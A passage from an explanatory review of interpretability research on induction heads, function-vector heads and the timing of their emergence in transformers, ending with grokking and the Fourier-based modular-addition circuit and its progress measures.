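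The results from their smallest models are harder to reconcile with the earlier work. In models with fewer than 160 million parameters, neither ablation affected the token-loss difference much more than removing random heads did. However, the 2022 paper's strongest evidence came from small models without MLPs, and all of Yin and Steinhardt's models have MLPs.

The token-loss difference depends so much on induction heads because ordinary text is repetitive. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, found that 31.7% of tokens in their training data completed a pair of neighbouring tokens that had already appeared in the same stretch of text. A model has many more earlier pairs to copy from at the 500th token than at the 50th, so learning to copy will make its token-loss difference much larger even if it hasn't learned to infer a task.

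Şahin and colleagues checked this by computing the token-loss difference only at positions where copying could not give the right token. An ordinary 1-billion-parameter model then showed no sudden jump. So the abrupt rise in the 2022 result seems to come mostly from the model learning to copy, at least in this model.

### Whether function-vector heads start as induction heads

Induction heads could still matter for few-shot learning if models need them in order to develop function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt tracked the heads in the seven Pythia models across eight checkpoints. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time the induction heads appeared and kept rising gradually.

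Many heads that ended up with high function-vector scores had high induction scores early in training. Their induction scores then fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the opposite direction.

They offer two conjectures. One is that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps models learn function vectors, which then replace it. This fits the order of events, but some function-vector heads never had a high induction score. The other conjecture is that function-vector heads combine induction with something else, and that their induction scores fall because their attention becomes more varied. But if the combination were essential, removing function-vector heads with low induction scores should do less damage, and it still does a lot.

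Observing training can't settle whether induction heads are a necessary step. Yin and Steinhardt suggested removing them during training, and Şahin and colleagues did something close to this. Their method, Hapax, excludes a token from the training loss if it completes a pair that appeared earlier in the text. The model still receives these tokens as input but isn't trained to predict them, so training encourages copying much less.

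The method suppressed copying without eliminating it. At the end of training, the Hapax model's accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66% lower than an ordinary model's. Having fewer tokens to learn from did not alone cause this drop. At step 5,000, a control model that ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random, repeated sequences with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the Hapax model. Only one of the Hapax model's 128 heads ever had a prefix-matching score above 80%, compared with 12 in the ordinary model, and that head developed gradually over about 1,800 steps.

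Şahin and colleagues then tested both models on 34 tasks that require the model to generate the answer itself, such as a capital or a translation. With five examples, the Hapax model averaged 19.5% and the ordinary model 20.6%. Some of these tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples by chance. When the researchers used only examples whose answers differed from the test question's, the Hapax model scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. On this stricter test, the ability emerged at about the same time in both models. Function-vector heads still formed in the Hapax model and mattered for these tasks.

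This makes it unlikely that few-shot learning depends on the sudden formation of many induction heads. A weaker version of the first conjecture remains possible because some heads in the Hapax model still attended like induction heads, although six of the top ten made the attended token less likely. The scores are also low, at about 6% for translation. The main comparison used only one training run of each model, but two further runs and a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

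### Copying meanings and functions

The 2022 paper described an induction head that also helped with translation, and suggested that literal copying and more abstract matching might be the same operation. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) examined four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and found that they largely use separate heads for the two.

A tokenizer might split "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". When a model is about to repeat the word, a token-level induction head raises the probability of "w". Feucht and colleagues searched for heads whose output at that point also raises the probability of "ax", the next token, on the theory that such a head is carrying the whole word. They call these concept-level induction heads. These heads tend to attend to the end of a word, where models usually store its meaning, and few of the strongest ones are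 also among the strongest token-level heads.

Ablating the token-level and concept-level heads separately in Llama 2 distinguished their functions quite clearly. Without the token-level heads, the model could no longer copy lists of nonsense tokens, but it could still translate words and give synonyms. Without the concept-level heads, it could copy nonsense but did much worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms. It could still copy ordinary English words after either ablation, since either route is enough. The results for Pythia were less clear.

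With 32 token-level heads removed, models asked to repeat a passage sometimes paraphrased it. Llama 3, for example, rewrote a loop in Python code as an equivalent single-line expression. A behavioural test that counted only exact matches would score this as a failure to copy, even though the model had kept the meaning.

Concept-level heads differ from function-vector heads, although the two scores are weakly correlated and the same head ranks first on both in each Llama model. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of concept-level heads from a prompt translating the Spanish word for "child" into Italian and inserted them into a prompt translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model produced the Chinese word for "child". When they instead transferred the outputs of function-vector heads between translation prompts, the word kept its meaning but came out in a different language.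 Concept-level heads therefore supply the word to translate, and function-vector heads supply the instruction about what to do with it.

Some heads seem to apply the induction pattern to operations. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examines prompts in which the answer to every sum is one too high. Several heads each contribute part of a "+1" function at the equals sign, in a circuit that resembles the structure of induction heads. The researchers found signs of the same mechanism in Llama and Mistral models.

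### Learning to infer a task in stages

None of this explains how a model learns to infer a task. *Beyond Induction Heads* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) studied that in a network small enough to follow closely, with two attention layers and an MLP that produces the answer. Each item has a different label under each of three tasks. The network is given four items with their labels, all from one task, and must label an item that isn't among them.

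With one head per layer, accuracy rose in three steps, and each step came with a different circuit:

- At 30 to 40% accuracy, the network ignored the examples and guessed from the new item alone.
- At about 75%, it also attended to the labels in the examples, but not to which item each label belonged to.
- At 100%, the first layer combined each item with its label, much as a previous-token head would, and the second layer used these pairs to identify the task.

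It may seem odd that labels could help without their items. Take a simpler version with two tasks and $K$ items, each with its own label. The network has memorized two candidate labels for the new item, one from each task. Since the new item isn't among the examples, its correct label can't be there either, so if one candidate appears, the other must be right. The wrong candidate is one of $K-1$ labels, and four of those appear, so this happens with probability $4/(K-1)$. Otherwise the network has to guess, which gives an expected accuracy of

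$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{2}{K-1}$$

For eight items, the predicted accuracy is about 79%. Minegishi and colleagues found that networks restricted to this circuit matched the prediction almost exactly. The circuit also works when the labels are shuffled among the examples, which may help explain why large models often do well on prompts with random labels.

With two heads per layer, the steps in accuracy mostly disappeared. Different heads developed different circuits in parallel, so overall accuracy rose smoothly. The attention patterns still changed abruptly, a reorganization that the accuracy score alone would not have shown. It is uncertain whether large language models learn this way. The researchers found similar attention patterns in GPT-2 XL, with items and labels combined in early layers and labels read in later ones, but they looked only at the finished model and did not test whether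 it depended on those patterns.

### What remains of the 2022 claim

The 2022 claim holds up fairly well for the token-loss difference, which is what Olsson and colleagues measured. In models of up to several billion parameters, induction heads contribute more to this difference than function-vector heads do, and models use induction heads for verbatim copying. The claim fails when extended to few-shot accuracy in models above 1 billion parameters, where function-vector heads matter much more.

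The claim that induction heads drive few-shot learning in larger models is easier to defend if concept-level heads and function induction count as induction. Models do seem to often find a matching place in the context and carry information forward from it. But the heads involved are often not the ones that pass the 2022 test on random tokens, so this broader claim is about a family of mechanisms rather than the heads that form during the jump in in-context learning.

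Behavioural tests could have corrected much of the mistake. The token-loss difference barely varies with model size, but Brown and colleagues had already reported in 2020 that few-shot performance improves with size, which was reason enough to doubt that the two measure the same ability. Testing a model with examples that don't contain the right answer also requires no access to its weights, and it can greatly change the result. On three tasks that involve whole sentences, this change lowered the score of the ordinary model trained by Şahin and colleagues from 39.2% to 4.7%, so most of its original score had probably come from copying labels. Even the main Hapax result is a comparison of test scores, and the rule for which tokens to leave out depends only on the text, although the idea for the rule came from the induction circuit.

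The 2022 paper proposed that the heads which copy tokens in a small model do something more abstract in a large one. Test scores couldn't have ruled this out, but ablations that controlled for the overlap between the two kinds of head could. Without this control, ablations had seemed to confirm that induction heads were essential.

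## What determines when induction heads appear

Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads formed in their own models after roughly 1 to 5 billion tokens, but they could not predict when the heads would form in a model trained with different settings. Later researchers have tried to explain why the heads appear abruptly and what determines when they appear. Most trained small networks on artificial tasks simple enough to analyze in detail, while one group fitted an equation to language models trained on ordinary text.

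### Why a circuit with three parts appears suddenly

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs on a few-shot task. Each sequence shows two handwritten characters with their labels, then repeats one of the characters, and the network has to give its label. The labels change at random between sequences, so memorizing them doesn't help. For a long time the network splits its probability evenly between the two labels in the context and is right about half the time. Then accuracy climbs to 99.99% in a single phase change, as heads in the second layer learn to attend to the correct label.

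A jump like this can happen even if no part of the circuit is hard to learn by itself. Suppose training has to adjust three numbers until their product is 1, and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-abc)^2$. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes $a$ at the rate

$$\frac{da}{dt} = bc\,(1-abc)$$

If all three numbers start at 0.1, then $bc$ is only 0.01 and $a$ barely moves. The other two stall for the same reason. But every small gain in one number speeds up the others, so a long plateau ends in a rapid drop. If we fix $b$ and $c$ at 1 from the start, $a$ moves about 90 times as fast and the loss falls smoothly with no plateau. (Singh and colleagues use a version with vectors instead of single numbers.)

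The researchers then used the equivalent method, which they call clamping, in the real network. They supplied the ideal result of some steps of the circuit from the start of training and let the network learn the rest. If a plateau remains, the network probably still has to learn several parts that depend on each other.

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | How the loss fell |
|---|---|---|
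| Nothing | The whole circuit | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Carrying that token forward, matching, copying | Much the same |
| All of the first layer's work | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | First layer's work and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
| First layer's work and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth |
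| First layer's work and matching | Copying | Smooth |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the jump comes from three parts that develop together: the previous-token head in the first layer, the induction head's matching, and its copying. Earlier work had mostly assumed that copying was easy and focused on matching.

The jump came later when the training data contained more kinds of character or more possible labels, and clamping also showed that these two delays had different causes. More kinds of character slowed only the learning of matching, while more labels slowed only the learning of copying. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder, though they did not test this. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) provides some support from an artificial recall task, in which doubling the vocabulary made the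 plateau about 1.7 times as long.

The number of heads also affects when induction heads appear. The second layer had eight heads, and all of them became induction heads to some degree. When Singh and colleagues trained networks with only one of the eight active, each network still learned the task, but later than the full network did. In the finished network, removing the strongest head lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point because the others compensated, and removing any other head had almost no effect.

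Clamping, like the smeared-key experiment, intervenes in training, but Singh and colleagues applied it to a single second-layer head in a very small network. Their work explains the shape of the jump and which changes to the data delay it, but doesn't give a formula for when it happens.

### A simpler solution that may get in the way

A network can also be slow to form induction heads because it has already found another solution that works fairly well. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, studied this with Markov chains, random sequences where the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current symbol. Most of their chains had two or three symbols. Every training sequence came from a new chain with randomly chosen probabilities, so the network had to estimate them from the context.

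The best method is, in effect, to count pairs. If symbol $i$ has been followed by something $n_i$ times so far, and by symbol $j$ on $c_{ij}$ of those occasions, then with $k$ symbols the estimated probability that $j$ comes next is

$$\hat{p}_{ij} = \frac{c_{ij}+1}{n_i+k}$$

For example, if there are two symbols and B has followed A eight times out of ten, the probability of B after the next A is 9/12, or 75%. A cruder method is to count how often B occurs overall and ignore the current symbol.

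Two-layer transformers began by giving every symbol the same probability, quickly moved to single-symbol counts, stayed there for a long plateau, and then switched rapidly to pair counts. One-layer transformers never switched to pair counts. Edelman and colleagues identified these stages from the models' outputs alone, by measuring how far the predictions were from those of each method. The attention patterns then showed that the two-layer network counts pairs by attending, in its second layer, to every token that followed an earlier copy of the current one. Averaging over those tokens gives the proportion of times each symbol has followed the current one. Edelman and colleagues call this a statistical induction head.

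Edelman and colleagues tested whether counting single symbols helps or hinders learning to count pairs by training other transformers on chains in which single-symbol counts carry no information. These networks learned to count pairs much faster and spent little time on the plateau, even when tested on the original kind of chain. The researchers say only that the simpler solution "may delay" the better one. This caution seems right, because changing the chains could also have made pair counting easier in some other way.

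Edelman and colleagues' mathematical analysis of a simplified network suggests why the plateau occurs. At the start of training, the second layer already receives a signal to match identical tokens, but the first layer receives no useful signal to look one token back and is mostly pushed towards the current token. Until the second layer has made some progress, the network's predictions match those from counting single symbols. The analysis also predicted that the first layer would temporarily favour looking back any odd number of tokens, such as one, three or five, although only looking back one is useful. They found this pattern, which the loss curve alone gave no reason to look for, in ordinary transformers shortly before the switch.

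The task is much simpler than language. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) also points out that the setup assumes unlimited data, whereas real training data repeats, so models can memorize parts of it.

### How long the circuit takes in theory

*The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning* (Reddy, 2024) reduced the induction head to a model whose three parameters set the attention scores directly. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) showed how gradient descent arrives at three corresponding parameters in a simplified transformer. This transformer reads $n$ items, each followed by its label, and must then give the label of one of those items.

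Muşat and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, 19 numbers can describe all the network's weights at every moment of training, though there may be thousands of weights or more. The proof relies on symmetry. If rotating all the items or labels leaves the data distribution unchanged, it must also leave the average training signal unchanged, which rules out any pattern of weights that the 19 numbers can't describe. In their experiments, only three of the 19 numbers became large. One makes each label attend to the item before it, another makes the final item attend to the label whose item matches, and the third sends the retrieved label to the output. These are the three jobs Singh and colleagues isolated by clamping. When Muşat and colleagues let only these three numbers change, the network learned slightly faster than before.

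They also derived how long each of the three takes to develop. The output develops first, in time proportional to $n$. An untrained attention layer returns an average of everything in the context, and the correct label's share of that average is proportional to $1/n$, so there is a weak signal to pass the average on. This resembles the plateau in the experiment by Singh and colleagues, where the network gave both labels equal probability. Matching develops next. It depends on the first layer having retrieved the right item, which an untrained first layer does only faintly, so the signal is weaker by another factor of $n$ and the time grows as $n^2$. Once the output and the matching are in place, the signal for the first layer is strong and it develops quickly. The total time therefore grows as $n^2$, so a context twice as long takes about four times as long to learn from.

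The assumptions are strict. All weights start at exactly zero, and every training step uses the average over the whole data distribution instead of a sample. The timing result also assumes that only the three numbers can change and that the question is always about the last item. Networks trained in the usual way, on random samples of data, still ended up with the predicted structure.

### An equation for language models

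Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, asked whether the date could be calculated before training a language model on ordinary text. They trained models of 50, 125 and 350 million parameters on a billion tokens each, with many combinations of batch size $B$ (how many sequences the model processes before each update of its weights) and context size $C$ (how many tokens each sequence contains). They added six Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, which gave 35 models in total after they excluded those that never formed induction heads. For each one they took the point at which the best head's prefix-matching score starts to rise steeply. The number of training tokens at that point is approximately

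$$N = e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

The number of updates is the number of tokens divided by $BC$, the number of tokens per update. With a context of 1,024 tokens and a batch size of 16, the equation gives about 46 million tokens, or 2,800 updates. With a batch size of 512, it gives about 407 million tokens, or 780 updates. A batch 32 times as large requires about nine times as much data but little more than a quarter of the updates. The window that Olsson and colleagues reported probably reflects their training settings more than any fixed amount of text needed for induction heads to form.

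The correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed token counts makes the equation look more accurate than it is. The number of tokens is the number of updates times $BC$, and $BC$ ranged from about 500 to 2 million, so the correlation would be high even if the equation's predictions of the number of updates were mediocre. Aoyama and colleagues also ran a fairer test. They fitted the equation to 28 of the models and predicted the other seven, repeating this until every model had been predicted once. These predictions accounted for 77 to 93% of the variation in the number of updates.

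In the configurations trained three times, the heads emerged after nearly the same number of updates in each run. At a context of 1,024, they emerged at about 3,200 updates for a batch of 16 and 810 for a batch of 512, both close to the prediction. (The paper gives these values as logarithms, which must be base 10.) For a batch of 16 and a context of 2,048, however, the equation gives about 1,800 updates, but the heads emerged at about 2,900.

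Model size had no detectable effect on when induction heads appear. The estimated effect is close to zero, but the margin of error is wide enough that a model ten times as large could need about a quarter fewer updates or a third more. All the models above 350 million parameters are Pythia models with the same batch and context size, so we don't know whether size would matter under other settings. Singh and colleagues found that extra heads speed up learning, but they compared one active second-layer head with eight, and even the smallest model that Aoyama and colleagues trained has eight per layer. Perhaps the benefit of more heads levels off early.

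Getting induction heads to form earlier, as some have tried to do with synthetic data, doesn't always produce a better model. When Aoyama and colleagues raised the batch size while keeping the total amount of data fixed, the heads formed after fewer updates, but the final loss improved only up to a batch size of 64 and then got worse.

### Longer contexts can speed up or slow down the heads

Muşat and colleagues find that induction heads take longer to form when the context is longer, while the equation for language models implies that they form after fewer updates. These results concern different tasks. In ordinary language-model training, the model predicts every token in the text, so a longer context adds tokens to each update and makes the training signal less noisy. A longer context also contains more repeated pairs of tokens, which can be predicted by copying. Both effects help induction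 heads form sooner.

Muşat and colleagues analyze a task with neither effect. The network answers one question per sequence, however long the sequence is, and their assumptions remove all noise from the training signal. Adding items to the context therefore only adds wrong answers to choose from. *The emergence of sparse attention* also isolates the effect of these added wrong answers, and reports that the length of the plateau grows as the number of pairs raised to the power of 2.25, close to the quadratic growth Muşat and colleagues derived.

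Aoyama and colleagues offer this explanation and suggest that the balance may shift in very long contexts. Once the training signal is clean enough and repeated pairs are common enough, the growing number of wrong answers could outweigh these effects and delay the heads. In one series of models with contexts of up to 4,096 tokens, they saw signs that the heads emerged later at the longest contexts, but they stress that they haven't established the cause or shown that this happens in general. Their measurements at a batch size of 16 also hint at a limit, since doubling the context from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens reduced the number of updates by only about 11%, when the equation predicts 35%. Applying the equation to models with much longer contexts would be risky.

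### When the heads do not form at all

Induction heads need text in which copying from earlier in the context helps predict the next token. Aoyama and colleagues describe this with two quantities. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the same context. Reliability is how often a repeated token is followed by the same token as before. In the sequence "A B C D E F A B E F", four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Two of those four, A and E, are followed by the same token as the first time, so the reliability is 0.5.

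They trained 60 small models on artificial text with different combinations of the two, and fitted a boundary between the models that formed induction heads and those that didn't. If $f$ is the frequency, heads form when the reliability is above roughly

$$0.156\,f^{-0.378}$$

At a frequency of 0.1 the required reliability is about 0.37, and at a frequency of 0.5 it is about 0.20. Reliability matters more than the number of repeated pairs. Text with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9 contains as many repeated pairs as text with a frequency of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.1, but only the first kind produced induction heads. This makes sense because the circuit copies whatever came next last time, which is of little use if it is wrong nine times out of ten.

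Other properties of the text mattered mainly near the boundary. At a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, for instance, heads formed only when the text also had a few very common words and many rare ones, as natural language does, and its words fell into categories whose members behave alike.

The boundary does not carry over directly to natural text. In the web text that Aoyama and colleagues used for their main experiments, 64-token contexts have an average frequency of about 0.17 and a reliability of about 0.07. At that frequency the formula requires a reliability of about 0.3, yet models trained on these contexts did form induction heads. One possible reason is that the artificial text spread repetition evenly over all words, while real repetition may be concentrated in names and set phrases, where copying is much more reliable than average. Aoyama and colleagues leave open whether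 spreading repetition evenly is realistic. They did find that natural text with too few repeated pairs can prevent the heads from forming. With contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, over 95% of the sequences contained no repeated pair, and no induction heads appeared.

### How much the forecast depends on looking inside

The equation's inputs, batch size and context size, are in the training plan, so using it doesn't require looking inside a model. Measuring what it predicts doesn't strictly require that either. Aoyama and colleagues also gave their models a behavioural test, which was to continue a random sequence they had already seen once. They recorded how often the model ranked the right token first and the right token's average rank among all possible tokens, then fitted the same kind of equation to each score. The table below shows when each score starts to change according to these equations,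 for a context of 1,024 tokens.

| Score | Updates at batch size 16 | Updates at batch size 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix-matching score (internal) | 2,800 | 780 |
| Average rank of the right token (behavioural) | 3,400 | 630 |
| Recall accuracy (behavioural) | 9,200 | 1,180 |

The average rank gives nearly the same date as the prefix-matching score. Aoyama and colleagues report that recall always improves after the attention scores do, so the average rank's earlier date at a batch size of 512 is probably an error in the fit. Recall accuracy is less useful because it stays low until the model ranks the right token first. At a batch size of 512, it made the model seem to have failed to learn the task, even though the average rank improved abruptly. A well-chosen behavioural score, such as the average rank, could therefore have replaced the internal one.

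Interpretability research identified the event to predict, the appearance of induction heads. Researchers who knew about the induction circuit had reason to test recall on random tokens and to expect it to change abruptly. The definitions of frequency and reliability follow directly from the circuit's copying rule.

Studies of small networks explain why induction heads appear abruptly, and they can predict how some changes to the task will delay them. The equation predicts when they will appear in language models, but its exponents come from fitting a curve, and nobody has yet derived them from the circuit. The 2022 finding has therefore led to a usable forecast of when one known mechanism will appear under familiar training settings, but not to a way to predict abrupt changes whose mechanism is still unknown.

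### In-context learning that fades again

*The transient nature of emergent in-context learning in transformers* (Singh et al., 2023) found that in-context learning can disappear if training continues for long enough. Singh and colleagues suggest that this happens when the training data allows competing strategies, such as memorizing each item's label in the weights and reading it from the context. Their 2024 task rules out memorization by changing the labels in every sequence, so it could show how the circuit forms but not why it might fade. *Strategy coopetition explains the emergence and transience of in-context learning* (Singh et al., 2025) attributes both the appearance and the fading to strategies that partly compete and partly cooperate. The equation for language models predicts only when the prefix-matching score first rises, not how long the heads will last.

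## How a small network learned modular addition, and the measures that tracked it

Induction heads are one component of a much larger model, and nobody has fully explained the rest of it. The network trained on modular addition is small enough that researchers could try to explain the whole network.

### The first report of grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained two-layer transformers with about 400,000 weights to complete tables of operations such as addition, division and the composition of permutations. Each network saw a random share of the entries in a table and had to fill in the rest. Every number was a separate symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4.

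In the most extreme example, the network trained on half the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly all of its training examples right within 1,000 updates. On the other half, it showed very little sign of generalizing until about 100,000 updates, and it needed almost a million to reach the same accuracy. The loss on the unseen entries was rising until about update 100,000, which would have been a good reason to stop training.

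Networks took longer to generalize when they had less training data. For permutations of five objects, with 25 to 30% of the table available for training, removing one more percentage point of the table raised the median time to generalize by 40 to 50%. Weight decay helped more than anything else Power and colleagues tried, and more than halved the data needed compared with most of the alternatives. They didn't explain what the network was doing before it generalized, but their plot of the output weights of a network trained on modular addition gave a clue. The numbers lay around a circle, each next to the numbers 8 higher and 8 lower.

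### The addition network

Nanda and colleagues chose addition modulo 113. The network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and has to give their sum, minus 113 if the sum is 113 or more. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 ordered pairs, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest.

The network is a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and an MLP of 512 neurons. It reads the two numbers and an equals sign, and at the equals sign it produces a score for each of the 113 possible answers. To turn the scores into probabilities, it raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. Each update used the whole training set, so one epoch (a pass through the training data) was one update. The weight decay setting was 1.

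Training accuracy quickly reached 100%. Test accuracy stayed low and then rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 epochs. This happened in all five runs, which differed only in their random seeds.

### Addition as rotation

Angles wrap round after a full turn, just as numbers wrap round at 113. If a network converts each number into an angle and adds the angles, it needs no separate step for the wrapping. Nanda and colleagues found that their network had learned to do this, in the following steps.

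First, the network represents the number $a$ by the cosine and sine of the angle $w_k a$, where

$$w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

The whole number $k$ is the frequency, which sets how many times the angle goes round the circle as $a$ runs from 0 to 112. Each number has its own learned vector, so the network can store these values as a table.

Second, the attention heads and the MLP combine the two numbers using the standard identities for the sum of two angles. If $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$, these are

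$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

Third, the network compares the summed angle with the angle $\gamma = w_k c$ of every possible answer $c$:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma) = \cos(\alpha+\beta)\cos\gamma + \sin(\alpha+\beta)\sin\gamma$$

The cosine and sine of $\gamma$ are fixed numbers for each answer, so this step needs only a weighted sum. The result reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer. The network does this for several frequencies and adds the results to get the score for $c$.

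The multiplication in the second step is hard for a transformer because it mostly takes weighted sums. But a head multiplies each value by an attention weight. In two of the four heads, the attention weight and most of what the head passed on each varied as a wave of one frequency, so the head's output contained products of waves. The other two heads made the waves from the first step larger. Nanda and colleagues guess that the network used heads for this because weight decay kept the stored values small. The MLP also takes part in the multiplication, but its role is less well understood. In a review that he later added to *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, an earlier write-up of the project, Nanda says that they never fully understood some details of even this model.

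### Three plus four, modulo seven

A smaller case shows why the network needs more than one frequency. Modulo 7, 3 + 4 = 0. At frequency 1, each step between consecutive numbers is a seventh of a turn, or about 51.4°, so 3 is at 154.3° and 4 is at 205.7°. These angles add up to 360°, which is the same direction as 0°, the angle for the number 0.

The cosine and sine of the angle for 3 are −0.90 and 0.43, and those for 4 are −0.90 and −0.43. The first identity gives (−0.90)(−0.90) − (0.43)(−0.43), which is exactly 1 with unrounded values, and the second gives 0. A cosine of 1 and a sine of 0 again mean an angle of 0°.

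The network would then compare this angle with that of each possible answer:

| Possible answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 or 6 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 2 or 5 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 3 or 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores 1 and the two highest-scoring wrong answers score 0.62. Converting the scores to probabilities gives the right answer only 31%. The highest-scoring wrong answers are a different pair for each frequency, so adding all three frequencies evens out the wrong answers' scores at −0.5 each, and the right answer's probability rises to 85%. A network can push this close to 100% by scaling up all its scores, but that takes larger weights, which weight decay penalises.

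Wrong answers can score much closer to the right one modulo 113. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. At frequency 35 it scores −0.99, so the two scores nearly cancel when the waves are added. An answer that is off by 16 scores above 0.96 at both frequencies, so a third frequency is needed to rule it out. The network in the main experiment used five of 56 possible frequencies. If we weight the five equally, the right answer scores 5, an answer off by 8 scores about 1.4, and one off by 16 scores about 2.6.

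Waves also help explain the circle that Power and colleagues plotted in 2022. Modulo 97, a wave of frequency 12 places numbers that differ by 8 next to each other, so their network may have been using that frequency.

### Evidence from the weights and from ablations

Finding waves in the network proves little by itself, because a sum of waves can reproduce any function of a number from 0 to 112. The number of frequencies is more informative, since a network that had simply stored its answers would be expected to need a little of all 56. In this network's table of number vectors, only six frequencies had a noticeable size, and later parts of the network made significant use of only five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Nanda and colleagues call these the key frequencies.

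The weights that connect the MLP to the scores fit this account closely. They depend almost entirely on ten patterns of MLP activity, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. The researchers worked out how the strength of each pattern depended on the two input numbers. For one pattern, at frequency 14, they got 44.6 times the product of the two numbers' cosines, minus 43.6 times the product of their sines. If the network uses the identity for the cosine of a sum, the two coefficients should have opposite signs and the same size, and their sizes are nearly equal. Across the ten patterns, the predicted functions explained 93 to 98% of the variance. A sum of just five cosines, one per key frequency, explained 95% of the variance in the network's final scores. The researchers adjusted only five numbers to fit about 1.4 million scores, so a fit this good is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

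They then tested the account by ablation. Removing any one of the key frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably. Removing the ten patterns from the MLP's activity raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 the network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability. Removing everything except the key frequencies from the scores lowered the loss by 70%, from 0.00000024 to 0.00000007. This improvement has no practical importance, since the network already gave the right answer a probability of almost 1 every time, but it shows that the other frequencies contributed nothing useful. Together, the ablations show that the circuit is both necessary and sufficient.

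The fit is less exact for individual neurons. A simple formula with a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance in 433 of the 512 neurons. Replacing those 433 neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%.

The networks from the four other runs used the same algorithm with three or four key frequencies each, and the frequencies differed from run to run. Nanda and colleagues also varied the number of layers, the share of pairs used for training and the modulus. Every network that was trained with weight decay and generalized used some version of the algorithm, though the fit was not always as close. In a network trained on 70% of the pairs, cosines at the key frequencies explained 99% of the variance in the scores, but in one trained on 80% they explained only 64%. Later researchers have disputed how far the account extends to other networks.

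### Splitting the network's scores in two

Once they knew the key frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could go back to earlier checkpoints and ask how much of the network's performance depended on them. They split the scores at each checkpoint into three parts:

$$s = s_{\text{constant}} + s_{\text{key}} + s_{\text{rest}}$$

The first part doesn't depend on the two input numbers. The second contains the waves in $a+b$ at the key frequencies, and the third contains everything else.

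- **Restricted loss** is the loss when the scores are only $s_{\text{constant}} + s_{\text{key}}$. It is low if the addition circuit works well by itself.
- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training pairs when the scores are only $s_{\text{constant}} + s_{\text{rest}}$. It is low if the network can still answer its training examples without the circuit, which means that it has memorized them.

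Excluded loss works because memorized answers should be spread thinly over all the frequencies, so removing the five that the circuit uses eliminates the circuit's contribution but should do little damage to memorization.

Barak and colleagues had introduced progress measures earlier in 2022 for a different task, deriving them from a mathematical argument about what training would amplify. The new measures came from reverse-engineering a trained network. Each is an ablation repeated at every checkpoint, so it shows what the network depended on at that point in training, not just what was present in its weights.

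Both measures can be computed from the network's outputs alone, given the full set of scores for every pair and not just the top answer. But the researchers looked inside the network to find out which waves to keep and which to remove. Someone with only the outputs would have had no reason to divide up the scores this way.

### What happened while the loss curves were flat

Nanda and colleagues divide training into three phases. The table shows what each quantity did in the main run.

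| | Memorization (epochs 0–1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400–9,400) | Cleanup (9,400–14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Falls | Flat | Stays low |
| Test loss | High | Flat | Drops suddenly |
| Excluded loss | Falls | Rises | Levels off |
| Restricted loss | High | Starts to fall | Keeps falling |
| Sum of squared weights | Rises | Falls smoothly | Falls sharply |

During memorization, excluded loss fell along with training loss. The network was therefore fitting its training pairs without any help from the key frequencies.

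For the next 8,000 epochs, training loss and test loss barely moved, but the network was still learning. Excluded loss rose steadily, which showed that the network was replacing its earlier method and relying more and more on the addition circuit to answer the training pairs correctly.

Test loss remained high during this time because the network's final scores added together the outputs of the circuit and the memorizing parts. On unseen pairs, the circuit favoured the right answer, but the memorizing parts contributed large, unrelated scores. When the researchers kept only the key frequencies, accuracy at these intermediate checkpoints went up, so the circuit could already add some pairs that the full network still got wrong.

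During cleanup, the memorizing parts shrank, test loss dropped, and the network's weights became much more concentrated on a few frequencies, as we would expect if weight decay was removing the others. The sudden improvement seen in grokking therefore came after most of the circuit had formed.

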